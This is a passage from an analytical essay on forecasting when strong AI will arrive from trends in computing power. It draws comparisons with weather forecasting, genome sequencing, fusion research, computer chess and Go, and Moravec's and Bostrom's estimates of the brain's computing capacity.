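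The protein result is also based on little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and found usable compute figures for only five systems. Two of these are versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network, so the improvement attributed to compute also reflects a change of method.

The weather result is the most convincing, but its straight line cannot continue forever. Nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the three-day error to zero, which is impossible because weather is chaotic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about 8%. It fits almost as well over the range they observed, and it never reaches zero.

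In 2015, Bauer and colleagues expected the next generation of forecasting systems to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Neural networks have since changed how much compute a forecast needs. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of past weather. Training took about four weeks on 32 AI chips. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and it was more accurate than ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one.

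GraphCast still depends on the earlier work. Its training data came from a physics-based model that had filled the gaps in decades of observations, and it needs a description of the current weather to start from. But nobody could have predicted its speed by extending NOAA's trend line, because that line describes what compute achieves with one family of methods.

Weather forecasting, like AI, improves as chips do. It has improved for decades, at a pace steady enough that someone in 1995 could have extended the trend to 2015 and been about right. That was possible because meteorologists had an agreed scale for accuracy and scored their forecasts every day. AI researchers have many tests but no agreed scale of general ability that shows where strong AI would fall, so it is much harder to use the same growth in compute to predict when strong AI will arrive.

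### Genome sequencing and the cost of new drugs

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. The human genome has about three billion of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has published what its sequencing centres spent per human genome, and the figures divide into three periods.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Time to halve |
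|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | about $525 | 33 months |

At first the cost of sequencing a genome fell about as fast as the cost of computing. Then sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of short DNA fragments at once, and used software to put the fragments in order. The cost fell by a factor of more than 900 in four years. Extending the trend of 2001 to 2007 would have given a cost of about $1.3 million per genome in late 2011, roughly 170 times the actual cost. After 2011 the decline was slower than Moore's law.

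Many people expected cheap sequencing to produce new medicines, since knowing which genes cause a disease should help companies choose drug targets. But drug research had been getting less productive for decades. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total decline of about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, using "Moore" spelled backwards.

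The tools had improved enormously in the meantime. Besides cheaper sequencing, chemists could make hundreds of times as many drug-like molecules a year as before, and automated laboratories could test them at a fraction of the old cost. Scannell and colleagues offered four explanations for the decline:

- A new drug has to be better than the successful old ones, which are now cheap.
- Regulators have become more cautious with each safety scandal.
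- Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and money.
- They overestimated how much testing more molecules against more targets would help.

The last of these applies well beyond medicine. Suppose that a company scores N candidate molecules in the laboratory and develops the one with the highest score. Let r be the correlation between the laboratory score and how well a molecule would work in patients. If both follow bell curves, the chosen molecule's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average, is

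r × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws. For a thousand candidates m is about 3.2, and for a million it is about 4.9. Testing a thousand times as many molecules therefore improves the result by only half. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.6 would do just as much. Scannell and Bosley developed this argument in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). If a company uses its cheaper tools to test more molecules, but tests them on a laboratory model that resembles the human disease less closely, it can easily end up worse off.

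A tool can also become so cheap that its price hardly matters. Sequencing 10,000 people would have cost about $70 billion in 2007 and about $5 million in 2022. Developing a new drug typically costs more than $1 billion, mostly for clinical trials and candidates that fail in them, so free sequencing would save a drug company very little.

Cheap sequencing may eventually have helped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that the decline in output per dollar had stopped around 2010 and that output per dollar had risen since. They attributed much of the recovery to better information about the causes of disease, some of it genetic. If they are right, the benefit came from improving r, years after the first big fall in sequencing prices.

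The price of sequencing was a reasonable guide to when a hospital could afford to read a patient's genome, because that task requires little else. It was almost no help in predicting when a given disease would have a drug. Forecasting strong AI from the price of compute assumes that building it is more like reading a genome than developing a drug, with compute as the main requirement. Weather forecasting and board games support this assumption for particular tasks, since performance improved directly with compute. Catastrophic forgetting is a possible counterexample.

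### Fusion and its known threshold

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, in most designs those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Because the nuclei repel each other, the fuel has to be extremely hot, and the nuclei have to collide often enough before the heat escapes. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated the fuel must be for a given gain in energy. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) collected experimental results on these measures since the early days of the field.

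Physicists often combine the three quantities into one number, the triple product:

n × T × τ

Here n is the density of the fuel, T is its temperature and τ is the confinement time, roughly how long the fuel would stay hot without further heating. Temperature is usually given in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius.

The first fusion researchers expected quick results. According to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the physicist Lyman Spitzer planned in the early 1950s to have what was essentially a prototype power reactor running within a decade. This seemed plausible because physicists had built a fission reactor four years after discovering fission. But the hot fuel escaped from its magnetic field much faster than theory had predicted. The Soviet tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, offered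 a way forward. British scientists confirmed its results in 1969, and other countries soon built their own.

The table uses measurements compiled in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. Each doubling time is calculated from two neighbouring rows.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10^16 | |
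| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.9 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10^20 | 3.4 years |
| 2039, projected | ITER, international | 7.4 × 10^21 | 14 years |

From 1969 to 1995 the fusion triple product rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently doubled at the same rate. Most of the triple product's doublings came in the first nine years, and progress then slowed.

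In 1995, tokamaks had reached about one-ninth of the level projected for ITER, a machine now under construction in France that should release much more energy than its fuel absorbs. Closing that gap, a little over three doublings, would have taken until about 2001 at the average rate since 1969, or until about 2006 at the slower rate since 1978. Wurzel and Hsu list ITER's result for 2039 and that of SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets that a private company is building, for 2027. The product of SPARC's planned values is nearly eight times TFTR's record.

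No tokamak has beaten the records set in the 1990s, though there is some disagreement about which machine holds them. ITER's *Fusion Energy* credits Japan's JT-60, rather than TFTR, with the highest triple product.

Fusion progress stalled partly because of the price of the next machine. Tokamak builders had advanced by making their machines larger, guided by measured relationships between size and performance, which they called scaling laws. Under one such law, as IFP describes it, doubling the radius roughly quadruples the confinement time. Increasing confinement time tenfold through size alone would therefore require 3.2 times the radius and 32 times the volume. Governments had to pay for this in one step, long before anybody could sell electricity. In a talk reported in ITER's *In terms of development, is fusion really different?*, the fusion physicist Niek Lopes-Cardozo said that spending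 would have to double about every five years to put fusion power on the grid before 2060.

The triple product also makes the stall look somewhat worse than it was. Higher temperature cannot make up for low density or short confinement time, and TFTR set its record at over 40 keV, well above the most useful range of about 10 to 30 keV. JET, a European tokamak, achieved a higher energy gain in 1997 without a record triple product. Its last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, were designed for long, steady operation and set world records for fusion energy from a single experiment, 59 and then 69 megajoules.

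The greatest recent advance came from a different approach, used at the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses a small capsule of fuel with lasers. On 5 December 2022 it released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers had delivered, the first controlled experiment to gain energy in this sense. Wurzel and Hsu report that by April 2025 the gain had reached 4.13 and eight shots had passed break-even. A power plant would need a far higher gain. The lasers draw over a hundred times as much energy from the grid as they deliver to the target, so even the best shot released less than a twentieth of the energy it used.

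Fusion gives a reason to doubt the dating formula. Physicists had calculated the threshold they needed to reach, whereas nobody knows the compute threshold for strong AI. They also had a doubling time based on 26 years of data and only about three doublings to go. Their forecast was still wrong by decades, because the trend depended on someone paying for each new machine.

### Quiggin's comparison of AI with fusion

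According to IFP, physicists were already joking in the 1970s that a fusion reactor was always 20 years away. The Australian economist John Quiggin applied the joke to AI in October 2026, when he gave *The Singularity has been postponed* the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

The post reprints Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). The book, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted that progress in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology would soon transform human life. Quiggin thought only its appeal to Moore's law deserved to be taken seriously. He pointed out that a thousandfold increase in computing over twenty years could have two very different effects. Computers might do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would gradually stop contributing to economic growth. Or they might take over more and more sectors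 of the economy, which would then also begin to grow at the pace of Moore's law.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If p is the price of computation, the quantity that people buy is

q = A × p^(−ε)

where A is a constant and ε is the elasticity. Total spending is p × q, or A × p^(1−ε). With ε = 2, halving the price doubles the amount people spend on computation. With ε = 0.5, it reduces their spending by about 30%. Only if ε is exactly 1 does spending stay the same, and Quiggin called this case a knife-edge.

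He suggested that the real value might still be close to 1 if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting, where linear improvements take exponential growth in computation. The algebra works if q units of computation are worth a × ln(q) dollars to a buyer, which makes an extra unit worth a/q. The buyer stops buying when this equals the price p, so p × q = a, and the buyer spends the same amount whatever the price.

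Elasticity matters for the date of strong AI because it determines how fast compute grows. If the price of compute halves every d years, the amount people buy doubles every d/ε years, where ε is the elasticity. For AI chips, d is about 1.7 years, so the amount would double every 1.7 years with an elasticity of 1 and every 3.4 years with an elasticity of 0.5.

So far the elasticity for AI has looked much higher than 1. Epoch AI's yearly growth rates for performance per dollar and for compute sold correspond to an elasticity of about 2.3. The same calculation for early 2023 to late 2025 gives about 4. Neither figure properly measures the elasticity, because AI also became far more useful over these years and people would have bought more of it at any price. The buyers are also mostly companies that build data centres in the hope of future customers, so their purchases reflect expected demand.

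Quiggin raised this problem in November 2026, when he reposted the review with a new preface (Quiggin 2026, *The singularity and the knife-edge*). He asked whether demand would grow fast enough to produce the revenue that data-centre companies expect. He argued that if AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, most of the money invested will be lost and companies will abruptly stop building data centres. In his view, if superintelligent agents are developed, AI will take over the economy. He found the first outcome a little more plausible, and linked to a chart showing flat spending on AI use, but thought that nobody could tell for sure.

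The argument from weather forecasting rests on a weak assumption, that equal improvements in performance are worth equal amounts of money. Thompson and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. In the fields they studied, performance rose only with the logarithm of compute, yet spending on compute grew by orders of magnitude over long periods. An offshore well costs about $650 million, so an oil company will pay a great deal for slightly better odds. Likewise, an AI system that finishes nearly all of a job unaided may be worth many times more than one that finishes half and leaves the rest to a person.

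The comparison with fusion is weaker than the argument about elasticity. People joke that the date for fusion keeps receding, but Sutton's 50% date was the same in 2026 as in 2015, so it had come eleven years closer, though one forecaster's consistency proves little. A more important difference is that people pay for language models that fall well short of strong AI, while a fusion reactor that produces half the electricity it uses is worth nothing to a power company. This makes AI less likely to run out of funding just short of its goal, though it still could, because the largest projects depend on investors who expect much higher revenue later.

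### Which differences remain

AI and fusion differ greatly in commercial spending. Governments worldwide spent nearly $1.3 billion a year on fusion in the early 1980s, by IFP's figures. By Epoch AI's estimate, buyers of AI chips spent about 46 times that annual sum in the last quarter of 2025 alone, without adjusting for inflation. Spending on AI chips has recently doubled about every 16 months, whereas Lopes-Cardozo wanted a doubling time of five years for fusion. Other sciences attract commercial money too. Drug companies spend enormous sums in the hope of profit, but for sixty years they got steadily less for their money.

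AI researchers can do most of their experiments on computers. A drug company must wait years for the results of a clinical trial, and fusion physicists may wait decades for a new machine. An AI researcher can try an idea on a small network in hours or days, and cheaper compute lowers the cost of each trial. Weather forecasting and chess programming share this advantage, which helps explain why progress in all three fields has followed the price of compute fairly closely. The advantage is smaller for abilities that must be tested in the physical world, such as repairing a machine or running a laboratory.

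Unlike weather forecasting, genome sequencing and fusion, AI may itself do research in its own field. A better weather forecast does not help anyone design the next forecasting model, and a working fusion reactor would not increase the number of physicists. AI systems already contribute to AI research. Bloom and colleagues found that Moore's law needed ever more researchers. If software can do some of their work, the supply of research labour can grow with compute instead of with the number of trained people.

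How much automated researchers would speed up AI research depends on whether the field is short of labour. Drug research slowed down even though its tools got far better, because the hard part was knowing what would work in patients. If AI research is mainly short of ideas and people to try them, automated researchers could greatly shorten the wait for strong AI. If it is mainly short of compute for experiments, they would have to share the same chips, and the price of compute would still limit the pace.

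## Computer chess and Go

Chess and Go each had a public goal, beating the best human player, and a measured trend of progress toward it. People forecast both wins in advance, so we can compare the forecasts with the actual dates. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about when a simple hardware forecast would have predicted. The win in Go came eight or nine years before 2025, the date Sutton had projected.

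### How speed becomes playing strength

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its own moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. Each level of the tree is called a ply. An evaluation function scores each position where the search stops, mainly by counting pieces and judging where they stand. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move.

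A typical position offers about 38 moves, so each extra ply should take 38 times as much work. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, put the actual factor at about six, thanks to a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has found one good answer to a move, it need not examine the other answers to show that the move is bad. A program that examines N positions therefore searches to a depth of roughly

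log(N) / log(6)

plies. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to win a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 76% for a lead of 200.

In the 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories played versions of his chess program Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Thompson found a gain of about 200 Elo points per ply for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. Searching one ply deeper requires six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points. Above 2,000, the gain per ply began to shrink.

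### Dating the win over Kasparov

Early forecasts about computer chess were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world's best player within ten years. In 1968 his colleague John McCarthy bet that a program would beat the Scottish champion David Levy within ten years. McCarthy lost the bet, but Levy did lose to a machine in 1989.

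A forecaster in 1980 could have done much better with the dating formula. The best programs were then rated about 2,000, and the human champion would be at about 2,820 in the 1990s. If each doubling of speed added 77 points and took 18 months, the date would be

1980 + 1.5 × (2,820 − 2,000) / 77 = 1996

Deep Blue won in May 1997. A doubling time of two years would have given a forecast of 2001, which is still good for an event that far ahead.

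Two errors in this calculation happen to offset each other. Each doubling of speed gained the strongest programs fewer than 77 points, but the speed of the best chess machines grew faster than the price trend.

| Machine | Year | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitech | 1985 | 120,000 | Won the North American computer championship |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 750,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
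| Deep Blue | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 4–2 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 126 million | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

Between 1985 and 1997, the number of positions searched per second doubled every 1.2 years. IBM achieved part of this growth by building custom chips and using 480 of them at once.

In 1990 Hsu and colleagues, who were building the machine, made a more specific forecast that turned out worse. They planned a successor to Deep Thought that would examine a billion positions per second, over a thousand times faster than Deep Thought. The extra speed would let it search four plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, that implied a rating of about 3,400, which was 500 above Kasparov's best. They thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. Kasparov agreed that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

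The forecasters' date was five years too early, mostly because the machine took longer to build. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the first chips arrived only in September 1995. The forecasters had also overestimated how much speed would improve the machine's play. Deep Blue won with about an eighth of the planned speed, but even at that speed the 1990 trend implied a lead of about 270 rating points over Kasparov. With that lead, it should have scored nearly five points out of six, but it scored three and a half.

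Between the two matches, Campbell and colleagues decided that Deep Blue's search was already good enough, so they spent most of their time on its evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. They added many of the new features to fix weaknesses that Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed. Sutton's summary of chess, that large-scale search turned out to be the key, is fair as a comparison of approaches, but it leaves out how much human chess knowledge went into Deep Blue.

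*Computer Chess*, an article by L. Stephen Coles in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, gave the most accurate published date for a computer to beat the world champion. Around 1994 Coles drew one straight line through the ratings of the best programs, which had risen 40 points a year, and another through those of the best humans, which had risen two. The lines crossed in 1997, at about 2,820. His accuracy was partly luck, because the best machine of the time was rated around 2,550, over 100 points below his line, and at the same rate of progress it would have reached the champion's rating in about 2000. Coles did not fully trust the line and thought IBM's new hardware might bring the win forward to 1994.

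All these dates refer to the most powerful machine anyone was willing to build. A six-game match also cannot show who is stronger overall, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out. On the Swedish rating list for chess computers, the best program did not pass the best human rating until 2006, so people with ordinary computers waited about nine years longer than IBM.

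### How much came from better software

Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and estimated very roughly that hardware accounted for half of this. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 50 points a year is 75 points per doubling. Tests of the program Rybka suggested that doubling the number of processors added only 30 to 60 points, which would make hardware's share 40% to 80%. Thompson and colleagues fitted a slope of 242 points for ten times the compute, or 73 points per doubling. This is almost the full 75 points, so it probably includes a good deal of software progress.

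Later experiments separated the effects of hardware and software by running programs on both old and new hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports a test of Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016. The experimenter repeatedly halved the program's thinking time, played it against a copy with twice as much time, and added up the losses in playing strength.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
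|---|---|---|
| From 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| From 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| From 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

There is evidently no single figure for Elo per doubling. The gain depends on how strong the program already is.

The same data show that better software greatly reduced the compute needed to play at a given level. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating with roughly 86,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes, more than 200,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the two programs do different amounts of work on each position and the ratings come from different lists. Still, the experimenter estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a good home computer from 1997, whereas programs of the day reached that level on home computers only around 2006.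 Home computers were therefore fast enough for world-champion chess about ten years before the software was good enough.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) covers a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good processors became about eight times faster in those years, so software contributed the equivalent of five doublings and hardware three. In Elo points, hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement, depending on the rating list. All the games were fast, so the result may not hold exactly for longer ones.

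The experimenter later ran a similar test with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, and concluded in a comment on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that no fixed percentage describes software's share of the progress. An old program gains less from each successive doubling of computing power, so software's share grows with the length of the period. A forecaster who measures the split over five years will therefore underestimate software's share over thirty.

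### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player can have more than 250 moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 350 moves. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes evaluating positions as an even bigger problem than the number of moves. A chess program can get a reasonable estimate of who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go, the value of a stone depends on the stones around it and on which groups will survive, and nobody could write good rules for judging that.

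Many people concluded that Go would stay out of computers' reach for a long time. Soon after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go, according to *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* in Smithsonian Magazine.

Around 2006, Go programmers found a way to do without the evaluation function. In Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the program plays random moves for both sides from a given position until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it wins 73% of the random games that begin with move A and 54% of those that begin with move B, A is probably better.

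The program does not divide its trials evenly. A common rule is to try next the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln(N)/n)

where w is the number of wins in n trials of that move, N is the number of trials of all moves and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried. The tree therefore grows deepest along promising lines. At the end, the program usually plays the move with the most wins in total, since 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials is safer evidence than 7 in 10.

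Monte Carlo tree search benefited from faster hardware because more trials give better estimates. According to Grace, a typical program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power, though the advantage shrank as both became faster. A program beat a top professional on the small 9-by-9 board in 2009. By 2014, the program Crazy Stone had beaten a professional on the full board with a head start of four stones.

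In Go, the size of the head start is a measure of skill, since one amateur rank is worth about one stone. Grace estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Sutton's chart has a separate line for MCTS programs, which is much steeper than the line for earlier programs. He extended the steeper line to get his date of 2025.

Other evidence available at the time pointed to different dates. At one stone a year, Crazy Stone's four-stone handicap would have disappeared in about 2018. However, Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2014 that progress had recently slowed, which suggested a later date. In *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu had predicted that a world-champion machine was possible within ten years. He expected it to use the same kind of exhaustive search as Deep Blue, at about a trillion positions per second.

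### What broke the trend

In January 2016, Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) introduced a Go program of the same name from its subsidiary DeepMind, and noted that experts had expected computers to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. That March, the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

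AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network suggested promising moves. DeepMind first trained it to imitate strong human players and then improved it through self-play. The value network was trained on the results of self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, a judgement that programmers had failed to write down by hand. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

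Hsu got the date right, even though his threshold of a trillion positions per second was millions of times too high. His error in compute was much smaller, because running a neural network on one position takes far more computation than scoring a chess position. Even so, someone who checked only the date would have overestimated how well he understood the problem.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Error |
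|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 80 years late |
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | About right |
| One stone a year from Crazy Stone's handicap | 2014 | 2018 | 1 to 2 years late |
| Sutton | January 2015 | 2025 | 8 to 9 years late |
| Experts cited by Google | Before 2016 | At least ten years away | About 10 years late |

Sutton projected that a computer would beat the top Go players in ten years, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol after 14 months and Ke Jie after 28. The projection was therefore off by about eight or nine years, depending on which match counts. At one doubling every 18 months, that error corresponds to 40 to 64 times the compute. A company as large as Google could buy that much extra hardware, so AlphaGo may have broken the trend mostly through spending.

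Miles Brundage made a version of this argument. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), he had proposed tracking several states of the art, such as the best performance on an ordinary computer and the best on the largest cluster. By that standard, AlphaGo and Crazy Stone belong in different categories, because AlphaGo had a large, well-funded team and a great deal of hardware, while Crazy Stone had a very small team and little hardware. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published by the Future of Life Institute, he later noted that AlphaGo's rating varied greatly with the hardware it ran on. Other Go programs had also begun to improve through deep learning before AlphaGo appeared, which narrows the gap between AlphaGo and earlier programs but does not close it.

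Spending is unlikely to be the whole explanation. MCTS programs gained less from each doubling of hardware as they got stronger, so 64 times the hardware would probably not have brought Crazy Stone to Lee Sedol's level. The learned networks made the extra compute worthwhile. They also needed compute for a new purpose, training before the match, as well as for search during it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a late-2017 version that learned Go without any human games. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. *On AI and Compute* attributes most of the difference to companies spending more.

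In chess, by contrast, the leading machines from the 1970s to Deep Blue all combined alpha-beta search with a hand-built evaluation function. Programmers made many improvements, but gradually enough not to disrupt the trend in ratings. Because no new method replaced this one, hardware could determine fairly closely when a machine would beat the world champion.

Hardware forecasts can be too early even when the method changes. A better method brings the date forward compared with keeping the old one, but the trend in Go already included an earlier change, from hand-written knowledge to MCTS. If nothing had replaced MCTS, the slowdown that Schaeffer and colleagues saw might well have continued, and the forecast of 2025 could have been too early. A trend measured just after a breakthrough is reliable only if further breakthroughs follow.

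### From a closed game to strong AI

Chess and Go have complete rules, so a computer can simulate them perfectly and always determine who won. Monte Carlo tree search and self-play both depend on this. AlphaGo could generate as many practice games as its hardware allowed. A program learning to run a company or treat patients has no exact simulator to practise on, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

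Success in a closed game also may not carry over to other tasks. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, and Coles expected its method to have little use in robotics. Schaeffer and colleagues called the strong game programs of 2014 "idiot savants". At the end of 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm. This was a step towards generality, although it still needed the exact rules of each game.

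Even in chess, "human level" covers a wide range. According to Hsu and colleagues, the first program to play as well as an average tournament player appeared in 1966. Deep Blue's win came 31 years later. A forecast of strong AI therefore has to specify which humans the machine must match and at which tasks.

Strong AI also requires many abilities at once. If ability i reaches human level in year T(i), then strong AI arrives in

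T = max(T(1), T(2), ..., T(n))

so the slowest ability sets the date. Suppose that a forecaster has a good trend for each of ten abilities, and that each has an even chance of arriving by its forecast date. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten arrive on time is only 1 in 1,024. If one general method drives progress in all of them, the errors will tend to go together and the chance could be close to one half. Sutton's argument for general methods therefore affects the date of strong AI even if every individual trend is right.

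## Moravec's 1998 forecast from the size of the brain

Forecasters of computer chess knew what rating a program had to reach, but general problem-solving has no such rating. Hans Moravec, whose price chart Sutton had shown, therefore used the human brain as his target. He estimated how much computation the brain does and predicted that an ordinary computer would do as much in the 2020s.

### From the retina to the brain

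Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts the calculation with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers could already imitate its work. The retina senses light, detects edges and movement, and sends the results to the brain. Robot vision programs do much the same with camera images.

1. The retina checks about a million small patches of the image for edges or movement, ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
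2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate comes to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time. His threshold therefore assumes that programmers know what each group of neurons does, as they knew for the retina.

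The third step is the weakest. Anders Sandberg, who later studied how to simulate whole brains, objected in a comment on Moravec's paper that the retina is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He roughly estimated that groups of cortical neurons exchange 10^16 signals a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the estimate could be off in either direction. The retina might pack in more computation than average brain tissue because it has to be thin, or the rest of the brain might pack in more because it doesn't have to be.

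Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue. By his figures, the machine examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary program used about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue's chips were thus equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, which fits that estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

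Moravec found this plausible, but he had no independent measurement of the fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as reasonable. Better software has since weakened the check further, because Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating while examining less than a 200,000th as many positions as Deep Blue. The 3 million MIPS therefore reflected how programmers wrote chess programs in 1997, and chess can be played with far less computing power.

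Moravec based his date on when the "brains" of human-like machines would cost about $1,000, the price at which he thought the machines would make economic sense. Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were already within a factor of a hundred of his threshold for computing power in 1998, but he didn't expect anyone to use one to imitate a person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

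Moravec's price data end in 1997 with a home computer that delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS at that price takes nearly 20 doublings. The dating formula gives 2017 if each doubling takes 12 months, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, and 2027 if each takes 18 months, his rate for the 1980s.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Many AI researchers scoffed at such dates because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched insects. Moravec replied that AI had spent thirty of those years on computers that did not get faster. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

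AI researchers had used the gains in computing to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In the 1960s they used machines costing a few million dollars. By the early 1980s many groups had $100,000 minicomputers, and by the middle of the decade individual researchers had $10,000 workstations. In 1990 a $1,000 personal computer offered the same 1 MIPS. After that the price could hardly fall further, so speed rose, to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Robots began driving across the country, and a theorem-proving program solved an algebra problem that had been open for sixty years.

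The best evidence for this account is computer chess. Computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess programmers for publicity, and chess programs improved during the decades when the rest of AI stalled.

In his comments on the paper, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Moravec's selection of examples. He pointed out that chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition were fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computation. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much. Moravec disagreed because he thought most human intelligence is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of both computation and knowledge.

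Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, funders should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model:

- There are 1,000 researchers, and each costs $100,000 a year.
- Each has a 100-MIPS computer that also costs $100,000 a year.
- The compute a dollar buys doubles every year.

The researchers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten of them and gives each a $10 million computer, they reach it in year 14, because a hundredfold increase is only six or seven doublings. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time. His model therefore also depends on how many experiments it takes to find the right software, and he had no trend from which to estimate that number.

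### Bostrom's and Kurzweil's thresholds

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar forecast at about the same time. His subject was superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, but his hardware estimates are for human-level AI. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower estimate. For the upper one, he counted signals between neurons:

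10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal

A synapse is a connection through which one neuron signals to another. Bostrom rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17. He thought the true figure could be much lower but not much higher, because large pools of neurons often fire together to make one signal detectable above the noise.

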